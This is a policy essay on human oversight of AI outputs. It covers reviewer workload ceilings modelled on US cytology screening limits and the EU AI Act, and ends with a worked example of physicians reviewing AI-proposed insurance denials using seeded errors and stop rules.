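Smaller changes give reviewers fewer combinations to think about. If a change affects ten parts of a program, there are 45 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other. Splitting it into five changes that affect two parts each leaves one pair to check in each change, or five in total. The other 40 pairs still exist in the finished program, so somebody has to test the changes together.

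There seems to be no direct evidence that any of these designs makes people accept fewer wrong outputs. The hackathon participants who preferred small pieces still accepted larger ones when time was short. In the more encouraging MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, but marks on suspicious areas were only one part of that support.

Telling reviewers more doesn't always make them more careful. In the coding experiment, participants were warned that the automatic checks were limited but still left most of the silent defects in place. Naito cites research in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias. People can also fill in the required fields dishonestly. In a 2024 NeurIPS experiment cited in the verification-first paper, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could fool it with invented justifications.

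Links also draw attention to what a document includes, which can make omissions easier to miss. A reviewer who opens ten links and finds ten accurate passages may not notice that the report omits the one study that contradicts it. A firm could test whether links help overall by planting the same errors, including omissions, in two sets of documents, adding links to one set, and comparing how many faulty documents reviewers approve in each.

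## Workload ceilings for reviewers, and a review limit worked out for insurance denials

Better tools can shorten a review, but somebody still has to decide how many reviews one person may do in a day. Most organisations leave this to managers. American federal law, however, limits people who examine Pap tests (slides of cells used to screen for cervical cancer) to 100 slides in 24 hours. This kind of limit is called a *workload ceiling*. Unlike arXiv's cap on submitters, it restricts each reviewer's work rather than the number of incoming items.

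Screening slides is much like reviewing AI output. Most slides are normal, abnormal cells are easy to overlook, and a miss may not be discovered for years. Software has also picked out suspicious areas for screeners since 2003, so regulators have already had to decide how much more work a screener can do with its help.

### One hundred slides a day

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) quotes the pathologist Ann Moriarty as saying that some laboratories paid screeners by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The press reports caused a public outcry, and both houses of Congress held hearings the following spring, according to the Federal Register (2009). Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in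 1988. The final regulations came out in February 1992, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

The current rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, contains more than the maximum:

- One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory they work for, and must take at least eight hours over them. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50.
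- The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each person, based on that person's results, and reassess it at least every six months.
- A second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners judged negative, including some from patients at higher risk, before the laboratory reports those results.
- The laboratory must record each person's slides and hours, and must not use the maximum as a performance target.

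At 100 slides in eight hours, each slide gets 4.8 minutes. Moriarty says that the original numbers had no scientific backing. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25 to 50 in Italy. The Wadsworth Center (2026) has proposed a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides for New York laboratories. The work may differ between countries, but a fourfold range suggests that regulators did not base their limits on the same evidence.

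Nobody seems to have tested whether the ceiling itself improved screening. Moriarty credits workload limits with much of the improvement since 1988 and thinks they did more than the proficiency tests that screeners must take. But the 1988 reforms also brought other checks, such as retrospective reviews, so the limits' effect is hard to isolate. Between 1992 and 1994, regulators enforcing the reforms closed ten cytology laboratories that they considered a threat to public health, according to the CDC.

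Individual limits seem to have had less influence than the national one. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He also told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone had screened too many slides. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory must have all of that person's slides from that day rescreened.

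### Counting slides that a machine has already searched

The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2003, selects 22 small areas on each slide. A screener who finds nothing abnormal in them can report the slide as negative. Otherwise, the screener has to examine the whole slide. Laboratories and inspectors counted these slides differently, so the FDA issued a common method in 2010. Under the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide counts as half a slide if the screener looks only at the selected areas, one if the screener examines the whole slide by hand, and one and a half if the screener does both.

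If f is the share of machine-searched slides that also need a full examination, the average slide counts as

0.5 × (1 − f) + 1.5 × f = 0.5 + f.

One person can therefore examine at most 100/(0.5 + f) slides a day. The maximum is 143 if a fifth of the slides need a full examination, and 182 if one in twenty does. A screener under pressure can get through more slides without breaking the limit by examining fewer of them in full.

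Three screeners cut back on full examinations when their managers asked them to speed up. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had them work at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally about 15% faster than that. Other staff rescreened every slide.

| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
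| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides with abnormal findings | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Misses, as a share of abnormal findings | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The screeners said afterwards that they had begun to treat subtle changes as normal. Sometimes they could not tell whether the yeast they remembered was on the current slide or on one from two slides earlier.

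The rise in misses from 11 to 21 could be chance (p = 0.08). The paper's counts for the fastest phase are also inconsistent, so the share of abnormal slides could be anywhere from 8.3% to 9.7%. But a second study of the same design, with three other screeners and a different device, found a similar pattern. Their workload rose from 77 slides a day to 114, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5% (Elsheikh 2012, *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*). Six people is a small sample, but both studies compared each person with themselves, so differences in skill between fast and slow workers can't explain the result.

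The faster pace was close to the legal limit. By the FDA's method, 118.5 slides with a fifth examined in full count as about 83, and the limit for the 6.7 hours a day the screeners spent on screening is about 84. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, which Elsheikh chaired, recommended an average of no more than 70 slides a day by the same method, and no more than seven hours of screening. The 70 is an average for the whole laboratory, so some screeners can do more (Elsheikh, 2015).

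Elsheikh's task force also calculated how little time the maximum left for looking at each slide. At 200 slides in eight hours, a reviewer has 144 seconds per slide. Handling the slide and using the computer take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds each. The FDA had accepted 200 partly because of daily rates the manufacturer calculated from shorter periods. The highest average in the trial, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for 4.2 hours a day.

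A newer device uses AI to select the images and has the same maximum of 200. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports that the median review times of 12 screeners ranged from 46 to 148 seconds and had almost no relation to how many abnormal cases they found. This only weakly supports a high ceiling, because it compares different people, and the faster ones may have been better at the job. Also, more than a third of the cases were abnormal, compared with about a tenth in Elsheikh's laboratory, and people tend to miss more abnormal cases when they are rare. To set a ceiling, an employer needs to know how many more abnormal cases the same person misses when reviewing ordinary work faster.

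### Rules that require a reviewer but give no number

Most rules on human oversight of AI set no workload ceiling like the 100-slide limit. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The Act does not specify how many outputs one person may oversee or how long each should take. Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

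These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the delayed obligations. Systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

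Naito observes that Article 14 assumes reviewers can examine what they approve, however much there is. European and British data protection law depends on a similar assumption. The published summaries of the British regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 mention no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and the commentary on the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist does not say how much time a review needs.

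Britain's rule against occasional spot checks in effect requires a review of every significant decision but doesn't set how long each review must take. The employer, and perhaps later a regulator or a court, has to decide whether three minutes counts as meaningful involvement.

Legislators have a good reason not to put a single caseload limit in such laws. Pap slides are fairly uniform, but Article 14 covers work as varied as exam marking and border control, so no one limit would suit it all. A law could instead require each organisation to set its own ceiling and show the evidence for it, much as the cytology rule requires a limit for each screener. By Bredt's estimate, almost every laboratory chose the highest limit it could, which suggests that organisations would do the same if nobody checked their evidence.

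Ben Green raises a more basic objection to oversight mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. The mandates may then make matters worse by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies adopt faulty algorithms while blaming the human overseers. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval.

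A workload ceiling helps if reviewers miss errors because they have too little time. But if they can't tell a good decision from a bad one even after an hour, as Green fears in some uses, a ceiling would slow the review without improving it. An employer can find out which is true by measuring how many errors reviewers catch when they have plenty of time. If they catch few, the employer should change the task or stop using the system.

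### Setting a ceiling from error data

Elsheikh's experiment suggests how any employer can find its own ceiling. The employer varies how many items each reviewer gets, hides known errors (*seeded errors*) among the real items, and plots the share of these errors that reviewers catch against their workload. The ceiling should be a little below the workload at which that share starts to fall.

The next table shows invented results for a physician who spends five hours a day reviewing insurance denials that an AI model has proposed.

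| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 91% |
| 20 | 15 | 91% |
| 25 | 12 | 90% |
| 30 | 10 | 84% |
| 40 | 7.5 | 73% |
| 50 | 6 | 60% |

Detection barely changes up to 25 cases a day and then drops, so the physician should have at least 12 minutes per case. The employer should assign workloads to days at random. Otherwise the busy days might also have harder cases, and the results would mix the effects of workload and difficulty.

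Real results would be much noisier. To have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 90% from one of 84%, the employer needs about 490 seeded errors at each workload. If six reviewers each saw one seeded error a day, that would take about 82 working days per workload. A small team could start by testing two workloads far apart, such as 20 and 40 cases, and stay at the lower one until it has more evidence.

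Seeded errors are more informative than the rescreening that the cytology rule requires, because the second screener also misses abnormal slides. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only about 30% of those the first screener missed.

The seeded errors have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or the test won't measure how well reviewers catch those mistakes. An insurer could use old denials that it reversed on appeal, after removing anything that would identify the patient. These errors are realistic, but somebody noticed all of them, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of subtler ones. The insurer should also plant some denials that are definitely correct, because a physician who overturned every denial without reading the files would catch all the seeded errors.

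### Six physicians and 600 proposed denials

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI model that reads requests for payment and proposes which ones to refuse. Before a proposed denial takes effect, a physician must examine it and can reject it. The inputs here are illustrative, and an insurer would have to replace them with its own measurements.

Six physicians each have five hours a day for review. At 12 minutes a case, they can check

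6 × 300 / 12 = 150 cases a day.

The insurer keeps 15% of that capacity free, so the limit is 127 cases, or about 21 for each physician. The slack allows for difficult files and uneven arrivals. It also nearly covers one physician's absence, since the other five can check 125 cases. Five hours may be too long, because Elsheikh's task force cites research in which most slide screeners became less accurate after four hours.

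The model generates 600 proposed denials a day. Reviewing them all would take 120 hours a day, four times what the team has, and the insurer would need 29 physicians to do it with the same slack. If the six physicians divided their time equally among the 600 cases, each case would get three minutes.

The result depends heavily on the minutes per case, which is also the easiest input to understate.

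| Minutes per case | Daily capacity | Limit with 15% slack | Proposed denials left over | Physicians needed for all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 510 | 90 | 8 |
| 6 | 300 | 255 | 345 | 15 |
| 8 | 225 | 191 | 409 | 19 |
| 12 | 150 | 127 | 473 | 29 |
| 20 | 90 | 76 | 524 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 51 | 549 | 71 |

An insurer that assumed six minutes per case could double its limit without hiring anyone, but on the invented figures above, its physicians would catch only 60% of wrong denials. At 1.2 seconds per case, the average ProPublica reported for Cigna, the same six physicians could sign 90,000 denials a day. The insurer should therefore base the time per case on its detection results, because an average from existing practice could already reflect rushed work.

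### The other 473 cases

The cytology rule limits how many slides a screener may examine but doesn't cover what happens to the rest. A laboratory can't report a slide that nobody has read, so it has to wait or send the slide elsewhere. The insurer's model has already produced an answer for every case, which makes it tempting to use that answer without review.

Suppose 10% of the proposed denials are wrong, meaning that the policy covers the treatment. Of the 473 cases above the limit, about 47 are then wrong denials and 426 are correct. The insurer can deny all 473 automatically, keep them waiting or approve them.

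| What happens to the 473 | The 47 whose treatment is covered | The 426 whose treatment is not covered | Who bears most of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic denial | Lose payment unless they appeal and win | Get the correct answer | Patients |
| Waiting | Get the right answer late | Get the right answer late | Patients, and hospitals awaiting payment |
| Approval | Get the payment they are owed | Get a payment they are not owed | The insurer, and later everyone who pays premiums |

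*Automatic denial* costs the insurer least. If the average request is for $400, the insurer saves about $189,000 a day, including nearly $19,000 that it owes to patients. It would also have no financial reason to hire more physicians, since extra reviews could only lead it to pay more. Patients can appeal, but many won't know that the decision was wrong, and each appeal also takes a physician's time.

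*Waiting* is reasonable after one unusually busy day. But if 600 proposed denials arrive every day, the queue grows by 473 a day and reaches 2,365 after a five-day week, which is nearly 19 days' work. For someone who needs approval before an operation, a delay that long has much the same effect as a denial. Patients would wait equally long whether or not their treatment is covered.

*Approval* makes the insurer pay for the shortage, which only the insurer can end. The insurer would pay about $170,000 a day for treatment that its policies do not cover. Each additional physician could review 21 more cases a day, and about 19 of those would be correct denials, saving roughly $7,600. If a physician costs $1,500 a day, the insurer gains by hiring. The 23 additional physicians it needs would cost $34,500 a day, a fifth of what it loses by approving everything above the limit.

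The insurer should therefore approve the 473 requests. It will probably choose the most expensive requests for review, but this does little harm when the rest are approved by default, because nobody gets a denial that a physician hasn't examined. Under a risk threshold, a badly chosen score could leave patients with denials that nobody had read. Approval by default also avoids reviews that cost more than they save. If the requests above the limit averaged only $60, another physician would save about $1,140 a day, less than the salary, so the insurer would do better to pay for the requests.

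One serious objection is that some treatments are dangerous as well as uncovered, so paying for them could hurt the patient. The insurer should put those cases first among the 127 and put any left over on hold for an urgent review. Another is that doctors might notice that the insurer pays most requests and send more doubtful ones. The insurer could audit doctors who submit unusually many and recover money from them, but not from patients who relied on an approval.

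Approval by default would be wrong in other fields. If a bank approved every suspicious transfer that its reviewers didn't have time to check, fraud victims would bear the losses. The default should be whichever result does the least harm to people who can't add reviewers and can't undo the decision.

### Testing the limit with seeded cases

The insurer adds six seeded errors to the day's cases, one for each physician. They take up six of the 127 review slots, so the physicians review 121 real cases and the insurer approves 479. The insurer must also make sure no real patient gets a letter about a seeded case.

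After 20 working days, the physicians have seen 120 seeded errors. If they caught 108, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%. About 12 of the 121 real cases each day are wrong, so the physicians miss slightly more than one wrong denial a day. Over 250 working days, about 300 people would be wrongly denied, or about 500 if the true detection rate is 83%. If every case above the limit were denied automatically, the number would be more than 12,000.

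The insurer should keep seeding permanently, because the seeds themselves may help physicians catch errors. Seeding raises the share of wrong denials among those physicians review from 10% to about 14%, and the experiments on rare errors suggest that reviewers catch more when errors are more common. If the insurer seeded for a month and then stopped, detection might fall, and the insurer would no longer be measuring it.

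One month is enough to judge the team but not an individual physician. A physician who catches 18 of 20 seeded errors also has a rate of 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%. After about six months, each physician will have seen 120 seeded errors, which makes the interval as narrow as the team's. The cytology rule happens to require supervisors to reassess each screener's limit every six months too.

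### Who decides, when to stop and when to raise the limit

Each denial should name the physician who examined the case. The physicians don't control how many cases arrive or what happens to those above the limit, so the insurer should also name one person, such as its medical director, who sets the limit of 127, signs the rule for approving cases above it, and has the authority to stop denials. That person's pay should not depend on how much the insurer saves by refusing requests.

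The medical director also needs a stop rule, written in advance so that nobody has to argue about it when money is at stake. For example, the insurer could stop issuing denials if

- the physicians miss four or more of the six seeded errors on one day, or
- they miss 19 or more of the 120 in a 20-day period.

If the true detection rate is 90%, the daily test will stop the work by mistake about once in three years. If the rate suddenly falls to 50%, the test will stop the work on about one day in three. The 20-day test is for slower declines. It will raise a false alarm in about 3% of periods when detection is 90%, and will catch a fall to 80% about nine times in ten.

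During a stop, the insurer looks for the cause and approves new requests, except those that might be dangerous. It should also re-examine denials from the affected period, as a laboratory must rescreen a day's slides after a breach. Rechecking twenty days of denials could take the whole team nearly twenty days. The medical director could start with the physicians and types of case involved in the misses, and with patients still waiting for treatment.

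The limit should fall automatically when fewer physicians are working. With four at work, capacity is 100 cases and the limit is 85. Managers should not be able to make up the difference by asking those four to review faster.

Raising the limit should take more evidence than keeping it. The insurer can add 21 cases a day for each new physician, once that physician has passed the same test. To give the existing physicians more cases, it has to show that they can work faster without missing more. Suppose it requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate to be at least 85%. The first month's result, 108 out of 120, falls short because the interval starts at 83%. If the physicians catch 216 out of 240 over two months, the interval runs from 86% to 93% and the insurer may try a shorter review.

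The insurer should cut the review time by one minute, to 11, which raises the limit from 127 to 139, and run the seeded test for another 40 days. The new limit stands if the lower end of the interval stays above 85%; otherwise, the limit returns to 127. A more accurate version of the model does not by itself justify raising the limit, because reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The insurer would need new seeded cases based on that version's own errors.
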